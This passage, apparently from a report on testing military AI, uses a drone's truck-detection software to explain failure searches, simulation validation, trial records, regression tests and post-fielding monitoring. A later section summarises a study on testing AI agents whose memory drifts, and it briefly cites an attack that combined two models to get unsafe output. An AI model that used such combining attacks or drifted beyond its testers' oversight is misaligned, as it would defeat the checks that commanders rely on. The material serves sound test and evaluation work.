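There is good evidence that a learned model's output can change abruptly on a single input, such as the stop sign with a few stickers on it. It is less clear whether detection rates also change abruptly. Suppose the box around each truck vanishes suddenly at some distance, and these distances are spread evenly between 1,000 and 1,500 metres. The share of trucks found then falls in a straight line over that range, even though each individual detection ends abruptly. *FalconTrack* (2026), a study of software that lets a drone recognise and follow a moving object,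 reports that all four of its performance measures got worse with distance as the target filled fewer pixels, which is what one would expect from the geometry.

A detection rate can drop abruptly when many vehicles share the same problem, as with the shadows at 10:00. So the premise holds for individual images, but for detection rates only in some conditions, and testers have to identify those conditions.

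Designed experiments can still estimate average performance well. Flights spread at random over the day give the right average for the drone, including its bad half-hour. A failure confined to 0.1% of conditions can lower the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a test that misses it will still get the average nearly right. The department's guidebook suggests that designed experiments may be enough for average performance, with separate tests to look for the worst cases. Testers need both kinds of test because an enemy who discovers a rare failure can make it happen often.

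Abrupt changes also make failures hard to repeat. Two flights past the same truck never produce identical pictures, so the system may miss the truck on one flight and detect it on the next. Testers who save the raw video can at least run the system on the same frames again.

### Why random sampling misses small failures

Suppose testers run 1,000 simulated flights in random conditions, and the software fails in a region that covers 0.1% of those conditions. The chance that no flight falls in the region is

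0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%.

Testers would need 2,995 flights for a 95% chance of at least one in the conditions where the software fails. Even then, they might not notice the failure. If the software misses 10% of trucks in all other conditions and each flight passes one truck, 1,000 flights would produce about 100 ordinary misses, and one more would not stand out.

Even spacing helps if testers know which factors to vary. A region that spans a tenth of the range of each of three factors covers 0.1% of the combinations, and testers would reach it in 1,000 runs with a grid of ten values per factor. The same grid over seven factors would take 10 million runs.

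Space-filling designs spread a smaller number of runs as evenly as possible. As a starting point, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) suggests at least ten runs for each factor, and more if results change quickly. Seven numerical factors would then need 70 runs. If the failure region could be anywhere, the chance that at least one of those runs would land in it is at most 7%.

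### Letting each result choose the next test

In a search, the results so far determine what to try next. A search works best with a measurement that worsens before the software fails. For example, a fall in the software's confidence score from 0.80 to 0.65 can show that conditions are getting harder while the software still draws the box. Searches often need hundreds or thousands of trials, so testers usually run them in simulation.

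In a boundary search, testers look for conditions where results change quickly. If the software marks a truck with the sun 20° high and misses it at 12°, testers can try 16°, then keep testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Three tests narrow the range containing the boundary from 8° to 1°, provided there is only one boundary and the results are repeatable.

Outlier search looks for results far from the rest. If confidence scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.60 is four standard deviations low and is worth investigating. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends both kinds of search for deciding where to test in the real world. It lists several tools, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool and BEAST (Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques).

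Adversarial search looks for conditions that make the software fail. In a simulation, a program might turn a truck, move it towards a wall and lower the sun, keeping each change that reduces the software's confidence score. It can try thousands of changes overnight, far more than a human red team, but only changes that the simulation can represent.

If each simulated flight takes several minutes, testers can use a metamodel to choose the flights. A metamodel is a statistical model, fitted to earlier simulation results, that quickly predicts the results of new runs. The search program then runs the full simulation where the predicted detection rate is low or very uncertain. In one common type, a Gaussian process, the assumed correlation between two results is

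correlation = e^(−*r*²/*λ*),

where *r* is the distance between their conditions, here as a share of the factor's range, and *λ* controls how quickly results may change. With *λ* = 1, results a tenth of the range apart have a correlation of 0.99, so the metamodel will smooth over a narrow failure between them. With *λ* = 0.01, the correlation is 0.37. That setting allows for narrow failures but needs many more runs.

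The smoothness problem therefore still partly applies to search. If the confidence score stays normal up to the edge of a small failure region, the search has nothing to guide it there and will do little better than random sampling. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds some.

The worst case that testers find may also not be the worst that exists. Formal methods, which use mathematical proofs, can sometimes put a limit on a model's errors. But the Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

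Search results, like a red team's results, are not failure rates. To estimate how often the drone would fail in use, testers need to do random runs inside and outside the failure region and estimate how often missions enter it.

### Automatic domain randomisation

With automatic domain randomisation, testers can generate varied scenes without designing each one by hand. They set a range for each condition, and a program draws values from those ranges. The program can vary the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, and the system itself, such as camera noise. Developers use the same method in training, so that a model is trained on too many versions of a scene to depend on the details of any one.

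In testing, the method is good at producing combinations nobody would have thought of. But it samples at random, so it can easily miss a small failure region unless testers combine it with a search. The results also depend on the ranges testers set. If visibility never drops below 5 kilometres, no scene will contain thick haze, however many are generated. Some of the failures will be irrelevant if the program can put deep snow under a tropical noon sun.

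Using the same scene generator for development and testing is another risk. The model may have learned quirks of the generator's images, such as how tyres or shadows are drawn, and will then score better than it would on real video. The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulations that are independent of the developers. This keeps the developers' goals from influencing the evaluation and, if the scenery is also new, makes the test less like the model's training data.

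### Making real images worse

Testers can also alter real video. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes *DeepTest*, a tool that changes an image's brightness and contrast, and shifts, resizes or rotates it. The tool uses a greedy search, building on the most promising change at each step instead of trying every combination.

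The drone's testers could imitate three conditions in this way:

- **Haze.** To turn a picture taken from 1.5 kilometres away in 10-kilometre visibility into one taken in 5-kilometre visibility, a program replaces each pixel with 0.56 × its own brightness + 0.44 × the brightness of the haze.
- **Motion blur.** A program averages each pixel with its neighbours along the direction of flight. Averaging over seven pixels imitates the 1/30-second exposure in the earlier example.
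- **Distance.** To make video from 500 metres look like video from 1,500, a program shrinks the picture to a third of its size.

Altering real camera frames keeps real trucks, mud and camera faults in the test, and people have already labelled the vehicles. Testers can also compare each frame with its altered version, knowing that the two differ only in the alteration.

Altered video imitates real conditions imperfectly. Real haze weakens the contrast before the camera adds its noise, while the program weakens the recorded noise along with the picture, so the altered frame may be too clean. Shrinking the picture to imitate a greater distance doesn't add the effect of the extra air or change the viewing angle. No simple adjustment can move a truck's shadow from where it falls at noon to where it falls at 16:00. Testers can check an imitation by filming the same trucks on a clear day and a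 hazy one, adding artificial haze to the clear video, and comparing the software's results on the artificial and real haze.

### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real people using real equipment (live), real people using simulated equipment (virtual), and simulated people using simulated equipment (constructive).

The earlier tempo trial already mixes two of these, a live drone and the extra, constructive trucks that a computer inserts into the operator's display. Testers could add a second pilot who flies a virtual drone from a simulator, and have one operator check the boxes from both aircraft. They could also simulate a missile attack without endangering anyone.

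The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures. A constructive test that runs at 100 times normal speed can complete 2,400 one-hour missions in a day on one computer. But some software works properly only at normal speed, and the computer could then complete only 24 missions a day.

The parts also have to be consistent with each other. If a real cloud passes over the test area and the real trucks lose their shadows, the inserted trucks should lose theirs too. Otherwise, the software or the operator may learn to tell the inserted trucks from the real ones. Even basic geometry can be inconsistent. Unity and Unreal Engine, two widely used simulation platforms, describe rotation differently, so a truck that faces north in one may face another direction in the other unless engineers convert the values correctly.

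### Checking a simulation against the field

Testers start validating a simulation by stating what they will use it for. They then choose the results to compare, list the conditions that might affect those results and decide how large a difference they can accept. Setting that limit beforehand keeps them from deciding afterward that a disappointing difference is acceptable.

Next, testers match field flights with simulated flights under the same conditions. Suppose they want to use the simulation to estimate detection rates and will accept a difference of 5 percentage points:

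| Conditions | Field | Simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear air | 92% | 90% | −2 points |
| Open ground, haze | 80% | 81% | +1 point |
| Woodland, clear air | 70% | 71% | +1 point |
| Woodland, haze | 42% | 62% | +20 points |
| Average | 71% | 76% | +5 points |

The average just meets the limit, but the simulation is badly wrong about haze in woodland. Perhaps it models the loss of contrast over open ground well but omits how haze hides gaps between trees. Testers could still use it for open ground and for woodland in clear air. For hazy woodland, they would have to improve it or rely on flights.

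Too few field trials can hide a disagreement between the simulation and the field. If the 42% came from about 20 vehicles, a standard statistical test might show no significant difference from the simulation's 62%, but that would be a poor reason to call the simulation valid. With many thousands of vehicles, even a difference of 1 percentage point might be statistically significant but too small to matter, which is another reason to decide on an acceptable difference first.

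The simulation should also vary as much as the field results do. The Department of Defense describes a fidelity score that measures both kinds of agreement. Leaving aside the resolution of the measurements, the score is

fidelity = e^(−½((*m* − *f*) / *s*_f)²) × e^(−(*s*_m − *s*_f)² / (*s*_m*s*_f)),

where *m* and *f* are the averages from the simulation and the field, and *s*_m and *s*_f are their standard deviations. A perfect match scores 1.

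Suppose the software first marks trucks at an average of 1,000 metres in the field, with a standard deviation of 100. A simulation with an average of 1,100 metres and the same spread scores 0.61. A simulation with the right average but half the spread also scores 0.61, but it would seriously underestimate how often the software marks a truck too late.

The department combines this score with a rating of the comparison data, from 1 for expert judgement to 9 for data from real operations, and a measure of how much of the intended range the comparisons cover. The result, a single number from 0 to 9, is useful for tracking a simulation over time, but it can hide a bad row just as the average in the table can.

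The smoothness problem also applies to validating a simulation. If a simulation matches the real system under four combinations of conditions, that is evidence about a fifth only if the behaviour of both changes gradually between them. A simulation that matches every summer flight could still be wrong about flights in snow. The Department of Defense warns that existing methods can't validate a simulation for conditions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear.

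### The gap between simulated and real results

*FalconTrack*, a recent study, measured the gap between simulated and real performance for a drone's vision software. The researchers compared five recognition methods on three target objects in two settings. For each object in each setting, they used 200 new simulated images and about 200 real ones, or roughly 1,200 of each kind in total. *FalconTrack* reports a gap for all five methods and attributes it to differences in lighting and appearance.

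All five methods had a gap, which suggests that the simulated pictures were part of the reason. For detection rates near 90%, the margin of error on the difference between two sets of 200 images is about 6 percentage points, so samples of this size can reveal a large gap but not a small one. The researchers held the drone's camera by hand to take the real pictures, so vibration and fast movement in flight could widen the gap.

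The cause of such a gap can be hard to identify if the simulated and real scenes show different places. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025), a study of laser-scanner data for automated driving, addresses this by comparing real and simulated data from the same location. The drone's testers could do the same by building a digital copy of the valley where they fly.

Much of the research instead examines how well models trained on simulated images work on real ones. *Mind the Domain Gap* reports that models kept their performance when half of the training data was synthetic. That is encouraging for developers short of data, but it doesn't show that a simulated test would give the right score.

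Researchers commonly measure the gap with mean average precision, according to *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025). This score combines detection and precision, and counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 10-pixel square box is 2 pixels off to one side, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%. That box is correct under a 50% rule but wrong under a 75% rule, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

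### When the simulation leaves out the condition that matters

Suppose the simulation has accurate trucks, trees and shadows but no dust. Testers run 100,000 missions at low sun, and the software never performs badly. They can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.003%, but only in conditions without dust. The drone in the earlier example finds only 50% of vehicles on a real road when the sun is low and there is dust. Another million simulated missions would strengthen the statistics but would not reveal this problem, because none of them would include dust.

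A simulation may look perfect to an expert and still lack a pattern that the software depends on, because learned models can respond to fine details in a picture that are irrelevant to people. A simulation can also introduce false failures. If it makes wet roads too shiny, the software may fail on them only in simulation, and developers could spend weeks fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

More realistic images close only part of the gap between simulation and reality. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) divides the gap for drones into differences in what the sensors see, how the aircraft moves and how complicated the surroundings are. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) argues that performance can also fall where hardware and software components connect. For the example drone, the video might lose detail in compression or reach the marking software late. The paper does not measure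 how much of the gap these connections explain, but its argument is a good reason to run the drone's actual software on its actual processor wherever possible.

### One cycle with the drone

The failure around 10:00 shows how simulation, search and flight tests can work together. Suppose all the earlier flights followed a valley road towards the south-east, at 35° north near the equinox. Testers know that the system fails in mid-morning, but not whether the cause is the sun's height, its direction or something else about that hour.

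They first build a simulation of the valley and check it against the existing flights at 8:00, noon and 16:00. Then they run 40 simulated flights spread evenly over four factors: the sun's height, the camera's direction relative to the sun, the distance to the truck and visibility. The average detection rate is 90%, and none of the flights shows a clear failure, but two have unusually low confidence scores. In both, the sun is a little over 40° high and roughly in front of the camera.

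A search program chooses 60 more runs around those two. In these runs, the detection rate falls to 35% when the sun is between 43° and 47° high and the camera points within 15° of the sun's direction. Under those conditions, the truck's shadow is about as long as the truck is tall and falls towards the camera. If the testers weighted all sun heights from 5° to 55° and all camera directions equally, this region would cover less than 1% of the conditions and lower the average detection rate by less than half a percentage point.

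The search also finds a failure on wet roads, where the simulated detection rate is 30%.

The simulation now makes a prediction that testers can check. The sun is at the right height around 10:00, but also around 14:00, when it is in the south-west. If the explanation is correct, a drone that flies south-west at 14:00 should fail too. Over five days, the testers fly past 20 trucks a day in each of these conditions:

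| Condition | Simulation | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, camera towards the sun | 35% | 41% |
| 10:00, camera away from the sun | 91% | 89% |
| 14:00, camera towards the sun | 35% | 43% |
| 14:00, camera away from the sun | 91% | 90% |
| Wet road | 30% | 88% |

The shadow failure is real, and it depends on the sun and the camera rather than the time of day. The flights at 14:00 are especially good evidence because nobody had previously seen a failure at that hour. The wet-road failure comes from the simulation, so the testers correct how it draws wet surfaces and repeat the comparison before using the simulation for tests in rain.

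They can now revise the performance envelope. The old warning, "unreliable around 10:00", would have grounded the drone when it could work and let it fly south-west at 14:00. The new one excludes flights with the sun 40° to 50° above the horizon and the camera pointing within 25° of the sun's direction. These limits are wider than the region the search found because that region's exact edges are uncertain. When the sun is at that height, a crew can still approach the road from the other side.

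Developers may prefer to fix the problem by adding pictures with such shadows to the training data. Testers would then repeat the flights that failed, but they would also need to run the search again, because retraining can remove one failure and create another elsewhere.

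## Recording conditions and judging how long results stay valid

Someone who reads the drone's revised limits a year later will want to know how the testers arrived at them. By then the developers may have retrained the software, and the people who flew the trials may have changed jobs. The reader has to work out from the record what the testers planned, what happened and what nobody tried.

### A completed record

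Suppose the developers retrain the software to fix the shadow failure, in which it missed most trucks when the sun was about 45° high and in front of the camera. The testers plan eight passes along the same valley road around 10:00, with ten trucks parked beside it.

| Field | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 22 September, 09:50 to 10:10 | 22 September, 11:50 to 12:10, because of fog |
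| Sun | 44° to 47° high, within 5° of the camera's direction | 55° high, 41° to 49° from the camera's direction |
| Instrument readings | Visibility above 5 km | Visibility 8 km, air 26°C, wind 3 m/s, light 88,000 lux |
| Software | Version 2.1, confidence threshold 0.50 | Same, according to the drone's log |
| Training data | Set 7, with new images of shadows | Same |
| Threat surrogates | Ten trucks of the enemy's model | Eight of that model, two civilian trucks with canvas covers |
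| Human interventions | None | Developer's engineer restarted the software after pass 3 |
| Runs | Eight passes | Six passes; crew aborted the last two when the processor overheated |
| Result | At least 80% of trucks marked | 54 of 60 marked (90%) |
| Not tested | Snow, jamming, vehicles under trees | Also the planned sun angle |

This record would be seriously misleading without the actual time and sun angle. In the earlier trials, the old version found 41% of trucks at 10:00 with the camera towards the sun, and 90% at noon. The new version also found 90% at noon, so the trial doesn't show whether retraining fixed the failure. A reader who saw only the planned time would compare 90% with 41%, conclude that it had, and lift the limit on flying towards the sun. A unit that then flew south-east at 10:00 might still miss six trucks in ten.

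A clock reading alone would have prevented the mistake.

The other fields matter too. The aborted passes would have added 20 views of trucks, so the software marked only 54 of the 80 views the testers had planned, or 68%. A unit in the field would have no engineer to restart the software, and might have lost everything after pass 3. If all six misses were views of the two civilian trucks, the software found the enemy's model every time, but a reader couldn't tell that from a record that listed only "ten trucks".

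The last row keeps readers from treating a missing result as a pass. An empty cell in a table of results could mean that nobody tested the condition, the crew aborted the run, or someone lost the data.

### Data cards, model cards and the test strategy

The Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems uses two kinds of document to record how the software was developed, which a trial record doesn't explain. A data card describes a dataset, including its sources, how people collected and labelled the data, its intended use, and decisions that affect the model's performance. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended use, the method of evaluation, and its scores in a variety of relevant conditions.

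The drone's data card might show that all the snow images came from one airfield on two days, and its model card might list a score of 90% for bare soil but none for snow at night. A unit in the Arctic could then learn from the cards, before its first flight, that the test results may not apply there.

The manual requires both kinds of card in the programme's test strategy, along with nine other things:

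| Required content | What it might contain for the drone |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | How much testing the danger of a missed column justifies |
| Data cards | Sources and labelling of the training video |
| Process for maintaining the test datasets | Who adds new flights, and who keeps some from the developers |
| Model cards | Scores by condition, and known gaps |
| Model metrics | Detection rate, precision, distance at first marking |
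| Simulation and its validation | The digital valley and its comparison with real flights |
| Evaluation of human-machine teaming | Trials with operators at several workloads |
| Alignment with the department's AI ethical principles | How a crew can switch off software that misbehaves |
| Measures to re-evaluate after fielding | Detection rate after a change of camera or enemy tactics |
| Safety evaluation | Effects of a software crash in flight |
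| Monitoring plan | Changes that may call for new tests |

The detailed test plans have to explain how the training data relate to the test data, which data are real and which are synthetic, and how the data and model versions have changed. They also have to state whether anyone trains the model during the test. If developers retrained a drone's model midway through a five-day trial, the average for the trial would combine results from two different models.

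One paragraph of the manual makes the cards mandatory in the test strategy, while another has programme managers develop them "as necessary". The manual also does not list the fields to record for each run, such as the actual time or the reason for an abort, and refers test teams to other department documents for reporting. A team could therefore produce all eleven items without recording the actual time of each run.

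### From test limitations to limits on use

Test reports usually describe limitations in the testers' own terms, such as "reduced recall at solar elevations of 43° to 47°", but a commander needs to know what to avoid and what to do instead. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that human judgement over a military AI system depends on a robust understanding of its operating boundaries. He says this understanding has to come from development, testing and training.

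For the drone, a one-page card might read:

| What the tests showed | Limit on use | What the unit can do |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks about 40% of trucks when the sun is about 45° high and in front of the camera | In late September, do not search towards the sun from 09:25 to 10:40 or from 13:20 to 14:35 | Approach from the other side |
| It marks 15% of trucks at night if they are within 3°C of the ground's temperature | Soon after sunset, an empty screen does not mean an empty road | Fly again later, or send a patrol |
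| In a quiet sector, 30% of its boxes are right | Expect seven wrong boxes in ten | Zoom in before reporting |
| No one has flown it over snow | Its performance over snow is unknown | Do not report snow-covered ground as clear |

The last row needs different wording from the others because unknown performance and poor performance call for different decisions. A commander may reasonably try the drone over snow when nothing else is available, as long as nobody takes an empty screen as evidence that nothing is there.

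Limits in plain language also go out of date sooner than the measurements behind them. The times in the first row are for 35° north in late September. In late June, the sun is between 40° and 50° above the horizon from about 08:15 to 09:05, and in late December it never gets that high, so the limit doesn't apply. The unit therefore needs a new card every few weeks. The drone already has a clock, its position and the camera's direction, so it might be better for it to calculate the sun's position and warn the operator.

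### Why evidence ages

A test result describes one version of the software, in certain surroundings, against an enemy with certain habits. All of these can change.

Changes in the surroundings are often gradual. After the harvest, trucks that stood among crops stand on bare soil. Grit scratches the camera's lens over hundreds of landings. The unit may also move to a place where the vehicles, roads and buildings look different. None of this changes the software, so these changes can't be detected from its version number.

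Enemy adaptation can be faster. In the earlier example, a new paint scheme cuts detection from 90% to 20%. If the enemy repaints a tenth of its vehicles each month, the drone's overall detection rate falls by 7 percentage points a month. It is 83% after one month and 76% after two, below the 80% that the brigade requires. The September trial's results would still be accurate for September, but by late November they would overstate the drone's detection rate.

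The manual requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. It names no thresholds, so each programme has to choose its own. For the drone, they might look like this:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | Stored video, the flights that failed before, and the search for new failures |
| The drone gets a new camera or processor | The same video on the new processor, or new flights with the new camera |
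| The unit moves, or the season changes | A comparison of local images with the training data, then flights in the missing conditions |
| Intelligence reports a new countermeasure | Flights against a surrogate for it |
| Monitoring raises an alarm | An investigation, then flights in the suspect conditions |
| Twelve months pass | A sample of the original trials |

The twelve-month limit is there for changes that nobody notices.

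### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Testers run the old and new versions on the same stored video and compare their results vehicle by vehicle.

Suppose the video shows 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them in snow. The old version finds 900 and the new one finds 915. The new version finds 60 vehicles that the old one missed, but misses 45 that the old one found. Thirty of those 45 are in snow, where the number detected falls from 40 out of 50 to 10. A programme that compared only the totals would miss this drop and send an Arctic unit a drone that performs much worse in snow than the old version.

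As with the independent test set, testers should add footage from new flights to the stored video over time and withhold some of the video from the developers. The stored video can't be used to test a new camera, because it was recorded with the old one.

### Monitoring after fielding

Testers can calculate the detection rate in a trial because they know where every truck is. A unit in the field doesn't have that information, so it can't calculate the rate directly, but it can track substitutes, such as the share of detections that operators reject.

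In the original trial, 40 of the 210 boxes were wrong, or 19%. If operators reject exactly the wrong boxes, a week with 200 boxes should produce about 38 rejections, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 55. A week with 80 rejections would therefore be a clear warning, but it would not show the cause, because an enemy who has left and one who has hidden can look similar on the operator's screen. When the drone moved to a quiet sector, 70% of its boxes were wrong because there were few vehicles to find. If the enemy repainted all 200 vehicles in the busy sector, the software would mark 40 of them and still draw about 40 false boxes, so half of its boxes would be wrong.

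A check with known vehicles helps to separate the two. Suppose the unit flies past 20 of its own trucks every week. If the detection rate is still 85%, the software has a 2% chance of missing seven or more. If the rate has fallen to 60%, the chance is 75%. Seven misses would be a reasonable alarm threshold. The check can reveal a scratched lens or a faulty update, but not the effect of the new paint, because the unit's own trucks don't carry it. To detect that effect, someone has to compare the drone's video with reports from patrols or satellites and look for vehicles that it flew over without marking.

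The manual requires test organisations to support this kind of monitoring, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also make it possible to detect data drift promptly, when incoming data no longer resemble the data used before. Returning to an earlier version is a sensible response to a bad update, but it is much less useful against an adaptive enemy, because the older software has probably been exposed to even less of the enemy's current behaviour.

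### AI agents that change without an update

The drone's model stays the same until someone replaces it, but an AI agent may change without being replaced. Agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources of information, and may keep a memory from one session to the next. In June 2026, the Department of War announced Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. The network's agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options.

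Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how far existing tests could support a promise like that. They went through 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. A practice counted only if the document made clear what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. The team then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that agents weaken:

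| Group | Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample them | The agent puts together new actions |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to query |
| | The set of connected systems is fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
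| | Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version |
| | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no one specified |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Behaviour is opaque, fast and spread over several agents |

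One of the study's scenarios illustrates the first assumption. A planning agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas and to reassign the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would file both proposals under "unit reassignment" and might examine only the first.

The fifth assumption matters most for judging how long results stay valid. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and hands it over from one watch to the next, without distinguishing its own inferences from observations. Its behaviour slowly comes to depend on what it has accumulated, but no version number changes, so normal practice doesn't prompt a new test. Wiping the memory at every watch would keep the agent's behaviour close to what the testers saw, but would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

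Richard and colleagues describe the problem in terms of an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects them. They think agents mainly weaken the argument. A team can run every required test correctly and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

#### Narrower claims and expiry conditions

The study proposes that a programme define a bounded mission envelope for an agent rather than certify it as generally reliable. The envelope would be a particular role in a stated context, such as advising on logistics for one headquarters. Testers would then sample scenarios from that envelope and report how much of it they had covered. The idea comes from the operational design domains of automated driving. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer easily, because roads and weather are easier to specify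 in advance than an operation contested by an enemy.

The study sets out ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. Some cover every step an agent takes to reach an answer, since it can arrive at an acceptable plan after an unsafe step. Others cover rules that block high-consequence actions, or the behaviour of several agents together. The study cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time alone. It therefore suggests reopening a programme's assurance case whenever an agent joins the team.

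To detect ageing, testers first need to measure normal variation by running the agent many times from the same starting point. They can then keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 12% of inputs, a 14% disagreement between the frozen and fielded agents may well be noise. A 35% disagreement probably means that the fielded agent's memory has changed its behaviour, and a new accreditation is due.

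The study proposes expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty whenever testers can't show something. For example, approval of a staff aid might lapse after 60 days, or as soon as someone connects a new data source, unless a particular officer renews it. This reverses the usual rule that old evidence counts until someone objects.

#### How far to trust the study

The reasoning about memory is convincing because it follows from how these agents work. But the study included no tests of its own, and its account of the strain on existing methods is mostly inferred from descriptions of the methods and the agents. It gives good reason to set an expiry date for evidence about a military agent. It doesn't show whether that date should be 60 or 600 days away, because it didn't measure how quickly such evidence goes out of date.

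Its sources are also limited. Public documents leave out classified programmes and the informal practices of experienced testers, so some of the gaps may already have solutions. The team also interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal relationships, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Those interviews add context but can't show how common a practice is. Many of the proposed methods come from other fields, and nobody has tried them in command and control.

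The study doesn't assess the eighth assumption, on supervision, because that would require experiments with people. The omission is significant, since military promises about AI agents rely heavily on human oversight.

### A survey of ten Pentagon projects

*Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, provides some evidence on whether programmes plan to keep monitoring their systems. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense about one AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and improve tactical decisions.

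EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring.

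The three uncertain answers are worrying because the survey ran from June to August 2025, at least six months after the manual began to require a monitoring plan. They may have innocent explanations. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. The manual excludes generative AI, and GAO's selection included agentic AI, so some projects may have been outside the manual's scope.

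The seven positive answers are statements about the future, and don't show what the monitoring will measure or who will act on the results. The six projects with known risks may also be in better shape than the four with none, since a team that looks carefully at an AI system will usually find some risks.

GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The survey therefore shows that uncertainty about monitoring exists, but not how common it is.

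GAO's findings on staffing cover the whole department. The responsible AI office had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. GAO recommended that the department address the staffing gap and write a charter for the council that coordinates this work. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported.

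## The case for operational realism and the objections to it

American law requires operational tests under "realistic combat conditions", and such tests cost money and time. The argument for them has five premises:

1. A system's performance depends on the conditions in which people use it.
2. Conditions in combat differ from those in development.
3. Testers can't infer the effect of that difference from development results.
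4. Tests can reproduce the conditions that matter.
5. Finding a fault late costs more than testing for it.

If all five are true, a military should test a system in combat-like conditions before its troops depend on it. Few people dispute that performance depends on conditions. Most of the disagreement is about what tests can reproduce and what a military loses by waiting for them.

### Why results change outside development

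The radar programs' best score dropped from 96.4% to 33.6% in new terrain, which is good evidence that conditions affect performance. Complete military systems show the same problem. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged the effectiveness of 11 systems in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and found four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. Its reasons included poor performance in some conditions that matter in operations.

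Many conditions make little difference, though, and a programme that varied all of them would waste most of its flights. Performance depends on conditions, so testers have reason to try some new ones, but they can't tell from that alone which ones to choose.

Combat also brings conditions that developers leave out. DOT&E often approved test documents only with caveats, such as insufficient coverage of arctic and tropical environments. It also listed a lack of operational context among the limitations of developmental testing. Developers could close part of this gap by adding such conditions earlier, and DOT&E wants to merge contractor, developmental and operational testing as far as possible. But developers can add only conditions they have thought of, and nobody knows exactly what the next war will look like. Anyone who calls a test "realistic" therefore needs to state which place and enemy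 they mean.

### The XM16E1 rifle in Vietnam

The M16 rifle is the best-known American example of a weapon that passed its tests and failed in combat. A letter to the Secretary of Defense, released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), lists the rifle's malfunctions among the scandals that led Congress to create DOT&E in 1983.

In the mid-1960s, the Army issued an early version of the M16 rifle, the XM16E1, to troops in Vietnam. Engineers had developed the rifle with one type of gunpowder, but the Army later approved ball powder, which made the rifle fire faster and left more residue. The chamber, which holds the cartridge, had no chrome plating and corroded in the damp. Many soldiers had no cleaning kit and had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning. Spent cases stuck in the chamber, and soldiers under fire had to push them out with a rod.

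*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes a Marine who recalled that as many as half the rifles failed in some fights. The figure is one man's recollection, not a measured failure rate.

A 1967 House subcommittee investigation found that the Army had let the manufacturer, Colt, use the older powder in acceptance tests, although most of the ammunition in Vietnam contained the new one. The rifles passed partly because the tests left out this operating condition.

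This is good evidence that acceptance results may not predict performance in combat. It is weaker evidence that a realistic field trial was needed to find the fault, because engineers had already measured the faster rate of fire on ordinary ranges. The Army had much of the information it needed but didn't act on it in time.

Testers can also infer much from development results when they know what will change and understand its effect. For example, the haze formula predicts contrast at distances where nobody has flown. Inference is much less reliable for learned models and for faults that need several conditions at once. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Schmidt and Guertin, the two most recent former directors of the test office, describe a mission that collapses because one drone can't connect through one network under one condition. The drone and the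 network could each have passed separate tests. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why the premise needs the word "reliably": testers can't reliably infer the effect of combat conditions from development results.

### Looking like combat and working like combat

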